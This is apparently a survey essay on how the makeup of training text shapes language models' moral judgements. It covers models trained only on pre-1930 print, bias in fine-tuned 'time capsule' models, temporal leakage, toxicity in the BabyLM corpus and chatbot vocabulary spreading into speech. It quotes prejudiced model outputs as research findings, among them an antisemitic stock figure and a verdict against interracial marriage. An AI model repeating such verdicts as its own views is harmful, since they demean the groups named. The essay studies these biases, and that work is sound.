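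Irony can make a word count show the opposite of what a writer meant. Mark Twain, who opposed American rule in the Philippines, wrote in 1901 that bringing civilisation to other peoples "has been a good trade and has paid well, on the whole". A program that counts "good" as praise would record Twain as a supporter of empire.

Words also change their meaning. Xie and colleagues show "gay" gaining moral relevance late in their period, but the word only came to denote homosexuality in the 1930s. Their curve therefore covers two different meanings of the word, and can't be used to infer how nineteenth-century authors judged same-sex relationships.

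Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, tracked 19 words that have both a harmless and an abusive sense, such as "snowflake" and "swine". They compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, and all 19 words moved from neutral to abusive. They attribute this shared direction to their sources, since newspaper editors kept out open abuse, apart from the occasional quotation, while most of the modern posts come from extremist forums. Simply counting slurs in the two collections would therefore make Americans in 1900 seem kinder than their descendants.

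A model trained on those newspapers would get plenty of polite prose and few slurs, but polite prose can still reflect the assumption that some people belong at the bottom of society. Removing pages with offensive words would leave that assumption in the training data.

### One model per decade

Another way to study old books is to train a model on them and see how its answers change. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 novels, nearly all bestsellers, from the 1950s to the 2010s. They fine-tuned three existing assistants separately on each decade's novels, making seven versions of each assistant. They had every version finish sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each. GPT-4 sorted the answers and got 46 of 50 right in a check.

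| Share of answers, 1950s version → 2010s version | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a man | 60% → 42% | 60% → 42% | 70% → 46% |
| Chief executive is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| Person who defaced a monument is Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |
| Credit card fraudster is Muslim | 0% → 40% | 0% → 4% | 18% → 28% |
| Volunteers who hand out food are Muslim | 16% → 42% | 48% → 36% | 18% → 50% |

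(The shares don't add up to 100 percent, because many answers gave no gender or religion.)

With only 50 answers per version, a gap of less than about 20 points could be due to chance. The fall in male chief executives is around that size, but it appears in all three models, so it is probably real. The word "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, so the models must have generalised from other men in charge or relied on what they had learned before.

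The result for religion goes the other way. In Llama, the share of answers that made the vandal a Muslim more than doubled, including a jump from 26 to 38 percent between the 1990s and the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the jump with attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For the fraudster, Llama's figure reached 72 percent in the 2000s version before falling to 40. The shift to newer novels therefore made this model less likely to assume that the boss is a man but more likely to name a Muslim as the culprit, so more recent text is not more tolerant on every subject.

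However, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. In Gemini and Mixtral, the change for the vandal is small enough to be due to chance. Llama's later versions also named Muslims more often as the volunteers who hand out food, so part of the rise may reflect later novels having more Muslim characters, in good roles as well as bad.

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the answers come mainly from the books, not the models. That seems right for chief executives. For religion, three models trained on the same novels gave quite different answers, so their earlier training must have mattered too. All three had already been through pretraining and post-training. The 1950s version of Llama is a modern assistant further trained on 64 old novels, which makes it a much less direct test than a vintage model like talkie.

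## What moral judgements does a model trained only on old print make?

A vintage language model is trained only on old print, which makes it the extreme case of an archive-heavy training mixture. In the invented example about married women's paid work, 80 percent of the archive passages condemned it, so a model trained on that archive alone would condemn it 80 percent of the time. Asking in modern wording would not change that, because the training data includes no web text. Several real vintage models now exist, so researchers can check whether anything like this happens.

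### The models

The largest model trained only on old print and released so far appears to be talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. When they announced talkie in April 2026, they were already training a successor on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It does not seem to have come out yet.

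In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which they trained mostly on books from Harvard Library. They chose 1913 as the knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text is meant to enter the training data, because it was the last year before the First World War. Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, has several versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In principle, one could ask each version the same moral question and see at which cutoff the answer changes.

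Two projects in other languages are much smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained three models on Polish print from 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines, for about $104 in rented computing time. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) did the same for Classical Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
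| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, by version |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.2 billion tokens | 1840 |
| Largest Polish model | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

All of these models are weak by current standards. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking a model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short scene, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Luo and colleagues measured 49.8 percent for talkie and 36.1 percent for TypewriterLM. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, scored 48.8 percent.

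Part of the trouble is that the questions are in modern English. When the researchers rewrote 2,048 of them in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose by about four points and GPT-2 XL's fell by seven, while talkie's hardly changed. A vintage model may therefore give a strange moral answer only because it has misread the question.

It would also be wrong to treat talkie as representing only the views of 1930, since that is just the date of its latest texts, as a post summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that talkie's training text runs from 1831 to 1930, probably with more from the later decades. Talkie is only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. On a question where opinion shifted between 1840 and 1930, its answers presumably mix views from the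 two periods.

### Twelve moral questions

Talkie seems to be the only one of these models whose moral verdicts have been compared with a modern model's in published work. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared them with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The researchers took their questions from two sources. One was a pool of about 420 wordings, mostly Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. The other was the General Social Survey, whose relevant questions begin in 1972. Because that survey is so large, they ranked its questions by how far opinion had shifted over time and kept the one with the largest shift in each subject. They then dropped questions about facts or predictions and any that a model without knowledge of events after 1930 could not answer. They used twelve of the 41 that remained, eight from Gallup and four from the General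 Social Survey.

The twelve concern married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, openly homosexual teachers, interracial marriage, women in high political office, the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying guns.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral words. Gallup had asked in 1936 about "the birth control movement", which few people today would recognise, so the sentence became "For married couples to use means to limit the number of their children is". The model first supplied a one-word judgement. It then received the sentence again with that judgement in place, followed by "The reason is that", and added a short reason. (After a plain "because", talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason.)

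Talkie did this 25 times for each sentence, drawing each answer at random according to its probabilities. Yakura and colleagues then chose one completion to represent the model, from the side its answers had fallen on most often.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. In Talkie's completions, the death penalty for murderers was "justifiable" because no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. Spanking a child who misbehaves was also "justifiable". Marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This last judgement is worded as a prediction about the couple's happiness, so a count of moral words would miss it.

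The sentences mentioned no period, so Talkie gave these verdicts by default, not because it was asked what people used to think. Its verdicts were less consistent on euthanasia and the punishment of children, where its 25 answers were divided between approval and disapproval, as one would expect if its texts contain both sides.

Yakura and colleagues also had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts on four of the twelve questions. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind and honest, on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. None of the twelve questions is about kindness or honesty, so the talkie group may have been reacting mostly to the model's views on race, sex and women.

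### How much of the difference comes from the old print?

The choice of questions exaggerates the distance between the two models. The four from the General Social Survey come from a list of topics on which opinion had shifted especially far, and all twelve concern contested matters. Both models would probably give the same verdict on robbing a neighbour or abandoning a baby. Yakura and colleagues therefore warn against generalising to moral topics at large. Chance is still a poor explanation for the disagreement. If both models had answered by coin toss, they would differ on ten or more of the twelve questions only about 2 percent of the time.

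It is much less clear whether talkie's verdicts match those of real people from its period. Gallup began polling in 1935, so the researchers compared the verdicts with the oldest figures they had for the eight Gallup questions. The verdicts and polls agreed in direction on five questions, but coin tosses would do at least as well 36 percent of the time. One of the three mismatches is abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about a specific case and talkie's sentence was general. Without that question, they agreed on five out of seven, and coin tosses would do at least as well 23 percent of the time.

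The polls also postdate talkie's texts, some by many years. Most people who answered Gallup's 1969 question about sex before marriage had been children in 1930 or not yet born. Even the question about married women's jobs dates from 1936, during the Depression, when many Americans thought such women were taking work from men with families. A mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents its texts, that opinion had changed by the time of the poll, or that print never reflected what most people thought, and eight questions are too few to tell which.

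GPT-5.5 is also a poor control. It is much larger than talkie, and OpenAI gave it extensive post-training, which probably makes it avoid taking sides. In 94 of 300 first attempts, it commented on the question without giving a position, so the researchers restricted it to a positive or a negative verdict. Its verdicts may therefore reflect OpenAI's decisions about how an assistant should behave as much as the text of the web.

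There are doubts about the talkie results too. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another. This matters because modern Claude models helped to post-train the instruction-tuned version. Talkie also took "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" to be about childbirth, so the researchers had to add the word "deliberately". They may have missed subtler misreadings.

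Talkie's web-trained twin would be a much cleaner control than GPT-5.5. Talkie and its twin are both base models with the same design, size and amount of training computation, so a consistent difference between their verdicts would have to come from the text. Suppose each model judged the sentence about interracial marriage 25 times, and talkie approved 3 times and the twin 22 times. The training text would account for nearly all of the contrast that Yakura and colleagues found on that question. If the twin approved only 10 times, much of the contrast would come from GPT-5.5's size or post-training.

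The team offers the twin model for "controlled comparisons" on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Yakura and colleagues recommend using it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two models' values yet, although it would take few resources.

Such a study would still need care, because old print has more scanning errors than web pages and covers different subjects. Levine and colleagues found that the twin did better than talkie on standard tests of knowledge, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Adding moral questions on which opinion has hardly changed would therefore help. If talkie's judgements on theft or cruelty were erratic, its judgements on marriage would deserve less trust as well.

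### Antisemitism in the Polish models

American newspaper editors kept most open abuse out of their pages, but Kocur describes a good deal of open antisemitism in Polish print before 1918.

To see whether his models reproduce it, he gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", which was then an Austrian province. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a newspaper column about the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure of the period's hostile writing. The 349-million-parameter model produced text in the style of a population report, with invented numbers. It gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as about 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews who had once lived there as 82,000.

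He also tried a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that". The larger model continued with a notice that a lieutenant-colonel's widow had given birth to a son in London, then items about an art exhibition and a millers' rally.

The first test shows that these models can produce antisemitic text when a prompt points them towards it. "The Jewish question" is a strong cue because the phrase implies that Jews are a problem to be solved. One continuation per model cannot show how often the hostile figure would appear, or whether other attempts would produce a defence of the Jews. It also gives no reason to think that the larger model is less prejudiced, since another draw could have reversed the result. The birth notice is equally weak evidence that the model is harmless under neutral prompts.

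Kocur therefore collected 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts from the larger model. A word list flagged 320 of them, about 12 percent, as mentioning a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. That is 9 percent, but with so few cases the true share of flagged texts could plausibly be from about 3 to 24 percent, or about 0.4 to 3 percent of all neutral continuations.

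That range leaves out a good deal because the word list covers only national, ethnic and religious groups. A continuation expressing contempt for women or servants would not count unless it also mentioned one of those groups. Using modern models to judge the rest doesn't solve the problem, because their results vary widely. When five of them judged 301 flagged continuations by Kocur's written criterion, the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent.

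### Text from after the cutoff

A vintage model can pick up knowledge from after its cutoff when later text gets into its training data, a problem called temporal leakage. In an example from Levine and colleagues, talkie is asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he signed. It names Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and lists several New Deal laws. Talkie also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

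The usual cause of these leaks is a wrong date. A library may catalogue a modern reprint under the year of the original, or an old book may carry a later editor's introduction. TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but it learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to periodicals that the catalogue dated by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

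Liu's first attempt at the Chinese model was less successful. Most of the books had no publication date, so he assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, were placed in the sixth century because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The model's training text was supposed to end in 1840, but when given a list of emperors' reign names up to that year, the model continued with the next one.

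To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. By their more lenient standard, the instruction-tuned talkie gave some correct information about 53 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it. Of TypewriterLM's two instruction-tuned versions, the one that did better on later events scored 20 and 0.6 percent. The low rates after the cutoff are only partly reassuring, because a model that recalls a fifth of the events its books describe at length will also fail to show most of the later knowledge that has leaked in.

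Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A date is either before or after the cutoff, but someone could have written in favour of racial equality in 1880 or in 1964. A model trained on an article about the Civil Rights Act could absorb some of the article's moral assumptions without being able to name the law.

The mixture formula suggests that leaked text would matter most when a question's wording is much more likely in that text than in old print. Suppose leaked text makes up 0.1 percent of a corpus. It has almost no influence on a question that fits old and new text equally well. If the wording is 100 times more likely in the leaked text, that text has a weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, compared with 0.999 for everything else, and supplies about 9 percent of the answer. If the wording is 1,000 times more likely, it supplies about half. A sentence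 about openly homosexual teachers probably resembles little that anyone printed before 1931, so talkie's judgement of it is among those that leaked text could influence most.

Leakage should make talkie's verdicts more modern, so it cannot explain why they differ so much from GPT-5.5's. Without leakage, the difference might be larger.

### Stand-ins for past people

If vintage models reproduce old moral judgements, researchers might question them in place of people who have died. The psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed this in the journal PNAS in 2024. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, they suggest that "historical large language models" could let psychologists study how people thought outside the modern world.

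The appeal of a model trained only on old print is that it will respond to questions an archive can't answer because nobody at the time thought of raising them. A psychologist could give it fifty versions of the same dilemma, changing one detail at a time.

One objection is that modelling texts is not the same as modelling minds. Some builders of vintage models make a similar distinction. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 and insists that it does not "know" the Victorian era, since its parameters only encode patterns in the period's writing.

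Old print is an imperfect record of people's moral views. People publish what they are willing to defend in public, and a man who beat his children in 1890 may never have written about it. Unlike a survey, print also gives more weight to people who wrote more. An editor who wrote a daily column for thirty years left thousands of texts for the model to learn from, while most of his readers left none.

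Varnum is aware of this, and in an interview with Scientific American he suggests weighting a model's responses to correct for who did the writing, and checking the results against other historical records. When too few farmers answer a survey, pollsters count each farmer's answer more heavily. But weighting works only if some farmers answered, and a vintage model has no respondents to weight. A researcher can ask it to reply as a mill girl, but if mill girls published very little, the reply will mostly reflect what other people wrote about them.

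Checking the model's answers against other records is a better idea. If a model matched what historians already know on a hundred questions, we could place some trust in its answers to new ones. The closest anyone has come to such a check so far is the comparison with Gallup, and a result of five out of eight gives little reason to trust the model.

A cheaper alternative is to have a modern model play someone from 1900. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) warn that such a model may bring present-day knowledge and norms into its answers, even with careful prompting or tuning, but they consider pretraining a new model for every period an expensive way to avoid this. On *Chronologic*, recent reasoning models score above 90 percent on knowledge of the past and on filling gaps in old texts, tasks at which talkie does poorly. The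 best of them reaches only 71.7 percent at writing a passage that could have appeared at the time. A modern model is therefore the better source for facts about 1900, but a vintage model does not need to be told to set aside what came later.

Historians have objected to talkie more sharply. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, argue that it passes off bigoted output as historical truth. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now, they also blame its training texts, which come mostly from white, male and elite writers, and want its makers to release the training data and work with historians and archivists. The complaint is fair when talkie is presented to the public as a voice "from 1930". It is a weaker objection to using talkie to study what old print teaches a model, because the purpose then is to learn about the texts themselves, including their bigotry.

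Yakura and colleagues take a middle position. They call such a model an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and deny that it represents what people in 1930 believed. They also propose a smaller-scale test, in which one would train a vintage model further on a single person's writings up to some date, then compare its answers with the person's later writings, which were held back from training. If those included private letters, the test would also give some idea of how well a model of someone's published opinions predicts the opinions they kept out of print.

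## What does recorded talk say about right and wrong that print does not?

Vintage models learn only from what people were willing to print. Recordings include some of what people never wrote down, especially the apologies, excuses and small reproaches of ordinary conversation. But most of the recorded speech that exists in bulk, such as talk shows, was also meant for an audience, so the speakers had different reasons for talking than a mother has at breakfast with her family.

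### Norms that nobody states

An etiquette manual tells latecomers to apologise. In conversation, people rarely mention the rule and simply say sorry.

Suppose Dana arrives twenty minutes late to help her family paint a kitchen. "Sorry, sorry, the bus," she says. "We've nearly finished," says her sister Ruth, who hasn't opened the paint yet, and Dana laughs. Their father begins to explain where to start. Ruth talks over him, stops, and says, "No, go on, Dad." He asks Dana for the brush, she hands him the big one, and he says, "The little one."

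Nobody has mentioned right or wrong, but a reader can infer at least five norms:

| What happens | Norm |
|---|---|
| Dana apologises before anyone complains | Someone who keeps others waiting owes them an apology |
| She mentions the bus | A good excuse points to something outside one's control |
| Ruth jokes about the delay and Dana laughs | Relatives may complain by teasing, and the person they tease should take it well |
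| Ruth stops and lets her father continue | Someone who interrupts should give the other person their turn back |
| The father says only "The little one" | A harmless mistake needs correcting but not blaming |

A model trained on many conversations like this one learns to predict an apology after a late arrival, while a model trained on manuals learns to predict the rule. Manuals are probably better for teaching a model to explain politeness, and conversations for teaching it to be polite. Characters in novels also apologise and tease each other, so the contrast isn't absolute. But novelists choose every line for a purpose, and few would include a detail as minor as the brush.

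Some of these everyday norms can be measured. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) studied video recordings of families, friends and neighbours speaking eight languages, from English to Siwu, a language of eastern Ghana. In about 41 hours of footage, they found 1,100 occasions, or about one every 2.3 minutes, on which someone needed immediate help with something small, such as passing a knife. In the cases with a clear outcome, people helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times.

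People gave a reason for about three quarters of their refusals, such as "I'm busy", and fewer than one in five refusals included the word "no" or an equivalent. People hardly ever explained why they were helping. Rossi and colleagues infer a widely shared expectation that people will help with small things and will give a reason if they don't. Relatives were no more helpful to each other than friends were. The main cultural difference was that speakers of Murrinhpatha, an Australian language, ignored requests more often.

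A text transcript would distort this picture. People usually helped without speaking but put nearly all refusals into words. After "Pass me the knife", a transcript may move on to the next remark, and a reader can't tell whether the listener passed the knife or ignored the request. If, say, people spoke in a third of the cases in which they helped, the transcripts would contain about 250 spoken acceptances and 90 refusals, a ratio of less than three to one, when the real ratio was more than eight to one. A model trained on such transcripts could learn that people are less helpful than they are.

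Parents may state rules more openly when they talk to small children. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and their caregivers. People labelled 1,371 of the utterances, and a program used these labels to classify the rest by moral foundation. Care and harm made up more than 95 percent of one-year-olds' moral language. By age six, fairness had passed 10 percent, while loyalty never rose above 2 percent.

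Care leads partly because the method counts "help Carrie wash dish" as moral language. But the transcripts also contain norms that a word list would miss. An adult who says "sweetheart one's enough" is teaching a child about fair shares without using a moral word. Children said that something was not fair more often than they said it was fair.

Ramezani and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on these conversations alone, and the classifiers sorted tweets and Reddit comments by moral foundation better than chance. Family talk therefore contains enough information to help a program recognise what a moral remark is about, but this result does not show whether the program would agree with the parents.

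### How often people talk about morality

*The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how often morality comes up in everyday conversation. The study used 50,961 transcribed snippets from 542 Americans who had carried phones with an app that automatically recorded a short stretch of sound several times an hour. At least three trained students read each snippet and labelled any moral content, using the five original moral foundations and a category for general words such as "right" and "wrong".

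Only 4.7 percent of the snippets had moral content. The five foundations accounted for 3.9 percentage points and the general words for the other 0.8. For comparison, the researchers asked 581 other people how much of their conversation touched on morality and ran a classifier on private Facebook posts.

| Source | Share with moral content | Most common concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People's own estimates | 21.5% | Care, then fairness |
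| 50,961 recorded snippets | 4.7% | Care, with purity ahead of fairness |
| 111,886 Facebook posts | 2.2% | Fairness (47.5% of moral content), then care (31.4%) |

(Purity is another name for the sanctity foundation.)

When people estimated how much of their moral talk concerned each foundation, they put care at 33.5 percent, fairness at 20.5, loyalty at 17.8, authority at 16.5 and purity at 15.5. Purity ranks high in the recordings largely because of one group, who wore the recorder before and after a meditation course and may have been talking about spiritual matters more than usual. The other groups were breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and adults over 65. Atari and colleagues used these groups because they had access to the recordings, and warn that the sample does not represent Americans in general.

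They suggest that people overestimate how much they talk about morality because a few memorable examples come to mind easily and because people like to think of themselves as moral. Both explanations seem likely, but the two figures also measure different things. People estimated the share of their conversations that touched on morality, while the labels applied to short snippets. If a conversation is six snippets long and each has an independent 4.7 percent chance of moral content, the chance that at least one has some is 1 − 0.953⁶, or about 25 percent, which is close to what people estimated. Real moral remarks probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the difference in units could still explain part of the gap.

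The labels were also fairly broad. "I love you too sweet pea" counted as care, and "Ew. That looks disgusting" counted as a concern with degradation, the opposite of purity. But most of what happened in Dana's kitchen would not count, because nobody there mentions morality. The recordings therefore show that people seldom discuss right and wrong, but their talk may still contain many norms.

A large collection of everyday talk would therefore give developers many examples of people treating each other well or badly but relatively few moral arguments, though not necessarily fewer than informal writing does. On the five foundations alone, the recordings scored 3.9 percent and the Facebook posts 2.2 percent, although the two sets came from different people and a program labelled most of the posts.

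### Who is listening

Private talk is also the kind of speech that developers are least likely to have.

| Kind of speech | Audience | What speakers want | Available in bulk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | The people present | To get along and get things done | No |
| Podcasts | Listeners who chose the show | Attention, advertising income, influence | Yes |
| Radio and television | A large public, often of one party or faith | Ratings, donations, converts | Yes, if the broadcaster permits it |
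| Film subtitles | Viewers who want a story | Drama | Yes |
| Parliamentary debate | Colleagues, voters and the press | Votes and a place on the record | Yes |

Consent is the main obstacle to collecting private talk. A recorder that someone carries all day can pick up friends and strangers who never agreed to take part. Rossi and colleagues obtained consent from everyone they filmed, and the collections they drew on contain only 10 to 90 hours for each language. At 9,000 words an hour, even 90 hours is about a million tokens. Atari and colleagues have published their data except for private Facebook posts and recordings that could identify someone.

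The BabyLM corpus shows how hard it is to find private talk, even for a small project. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 56 percent of the corpus's 98 million words come from transcribed or scripted speech. Although the corpus was designed around speech, most of that speech is performance. Film subtitles make up 31 percent of the corpus and subtitles of educational videos 11 percent. Dialogue from the British National Corpus supplies 8 percent, speech to children 5 percent and telephone conversations 1 percent.

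Many podcasts are conversational, but not all. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch. In most general categories, 60 to 75 percent of episodes met these criteria, but only 16.2 percent of those on religion and spirituality did. Religious podcasts, where one would expect the most explicit moral teaching, may resemble printed sermons more than everyday talk.

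Podcast hosts also have something to sell. In surveys cited by Litterer and colleagues, 28 percent of podcast listeners had bought a product because of a show and 36 percent had changed their lifestyle. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, hosts build a one-sided bond with their audience through informal stories, which makes listeners trust them more and question them less. Training data drawn from podcasts would therefore contain a lot of friendliness with a commercial purpose.

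Broadcasting offers more material. *Religious Radio Across America* (Pew Research Center, 2026) draws on around 440,000 hours recorded from American religious stations in a single month. That is almost as much as the Common Pile's YouTube collection, although some of the radio is presumably music. The great majority of the stations are Christian. Pew found that politics is a modest part of the output on many stations. Those that discuss it most tend to use commentary and phone-ins and are much more likely to take sides.

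Television news in the United States can be just as one-sided. Lanning's *Changing channels* compares the language of two cable networks, Fox News and MSNBC, in three election years, using transcripts of some 283 million words. About 93 percent of people who get their news mainly from Fox lean Republican, and 95 percent of those who rely mainly on MSNBC lean Democratic. A host can take such an audience's values for granted instead of arguing for them.

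Audience size may also matter. In a study reported by PsyPost, American political language was more moralised in national settings than in local ones. The researchers compared speeches, tweets by senators and mayors, and Reddit comments about COVID-19 in national and city forums. Since the pattern extends to tweets and comments, it seems to depend more on the audience than on whether people are speaking or writing.

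Parliamentary speakers are unusually direct about what they want. *The Moralization Corpus* covers German passages that use a moral value to support a demand. In parliamentary debates, 66 percent of the demands were explicit, as in a call for stricter laws against racist violence. People who wrote letters to newspapers more often left the demand implicit, for instance by calling it outrageous that politicians ignore children's needs. Members of parliament may be more explicit because, unlike letter writers, they can propose laws and vote for them.

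Differences in subject matter can also look like differences between speech and print. *MOKA* (2023), a study of moral language in written news, found that authority plays a much larger part there than on social media, because so much news is about politicians. A corpus of parliamentary speeches would probably have a similar emphasis for the same reason.

Film dialogue is scripted speech. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes earlier research that identified the moral foundations at stake in film scenes of moral conflict. Screenwriters need such conflict to keep a story going, so subtitles probably contain far more betrayal and revenge than most people's lives do.

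Few published studies have examined moral language in podcasts and broadcasts. Nobody seems to have repeated Atari and colleagues' count, using the same labels, for sermons, phone-ins and private conversations. Doing so would show how much the audience changes what people moralise about.

### Toxic language in BabyLM

Speech can also be harsher than print. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared the BabyLM corpus with a mixture of Wikipedia and online books like the one used to train BERT. They used one classifier to flag toxic sentences and another to flag hate speech.

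| | BabyLM | Wikipedia and books |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 3.12% | 0.95% |
| Hate speech | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| Average sentence length | 15.9 words | 19.8 words |

BabyLM's sentences are shorter, so the gap is wider per word. For the same number of words, BabyLM has about four times as many toxic sentences and twice as many with hate speech.

The toxicity rates cover the whole corpus, so they don't show how much of the toxicity comes from speech. If the written part of BabyLM had as low a toxicity rate as Wikipedia and books, 4 to 5 percent of the spoken sentences would have to be toxic to produce the overall rate. Film subtitles are the most likely cause, since they are the largest source and include crime and war films. These figures are not evidence that families talk this way at home.

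Trhlik and colleagues also measured how positive or negative the sentences about various groups were. BabyLM was mostly the more negative of the two, especially on LGBTQ+ topics. Old films could be the cause here too.

Both classifiers were built for written comments and posts, so they might misclassify speech. To check, the researchers read 200 flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language. False alarms alone therefore don't explain the high rate.

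That check can't find the toxic sentences that the classifiers missed. "Oh, well done" can be praise or contempt depending on the tone, which a transcript doesn't preserve. The classifiers also judge each sentence alone. If a film villain uses a slur and the hero throws him out of the bar, the classifiers count the slur as toxic and the hero's response as neutral, although the scene condemns the slur. Friends may also insult each other affectionately.

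No one seems to have measured how often toxicity classifiers miss abuse in transcripts. The nearest evidence is a test in *The Moralization Corpus*, in which language models labelled 59 percent of 150 German passages as moralising, while experts labelled 38 percent and student assistants 23 to 24 percent. The models often reacted to words such as "duty", even in neutral passages or quotations, and missed implied demands and irony. The study found no effect of genre in the cases where models and people largely agreed, so there is no sign that debates and interviews were harder than print. But those texts were edited, and the models would probably do worse on a conversation like Dana's, where nearly everything is implied.

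### Chatbot words in recent speech

Unlike print from before 2022, recent unscripted speech may contain chatbot language, because people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary even though they can't paste its sentences into a live conversation.

For a 2026 revision of their paper, Yakura and colleagues transcribed podcasts from 2017 to April 2026 and used a classifier to select the 824,634 episodes that sounded spontaneous. They then looked at words that OpenAI's GPT models add unusually often when they edit human writing, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had not come out in November 2022, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same course until then.

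In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use later fell to 15 percent below the expected level, by which time it was notorious as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. Of the 36 words most typical of the GPT models, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with made-up release dates from before ChatGPT, they found no such rise.

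In an experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

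A smaller study supports the same conclusion, but less convincingly. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from 17 mostly science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while synonyms showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. One of the five words is "align", which people who discuss AI now use as a technical term. The Lex Fridman podcast makes up 31 percent of the later words and 21 percent of the earlier ones, so part of the change could come from how its host and guests talk.

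Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point for training models. Their evidence supports this for vocabulary, at least in the kinds of podcast where the effect was strong, but in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common. Neither study measured moral judgements, and people who say "meticulous" more often may not have adopted a chatbot's views on moral questions such as euthanasia.

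If chatbots do influence those views, new recordings would be a misleading check on a model's values. People might repeat a moral judgement they had picked up from a chatbot, and a developer would mistake this for independent human agreement. The risk is greater with scripted videos, because a presenter can read out text that a chatbot wrote. Recordings made before November 2022 avoid both problems. They include the podcast corpus from May and June 2020 and decades of broadcasts and parliamentary debates.

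## What do scanning errors do to what a model learns?

Software has to convert recordings and old pages into training text, and the conversion adds errors. In old print, some of these errors change a page's moral meaning, but many more only make the page harder for a model to learn from.

### How old pages go wrong

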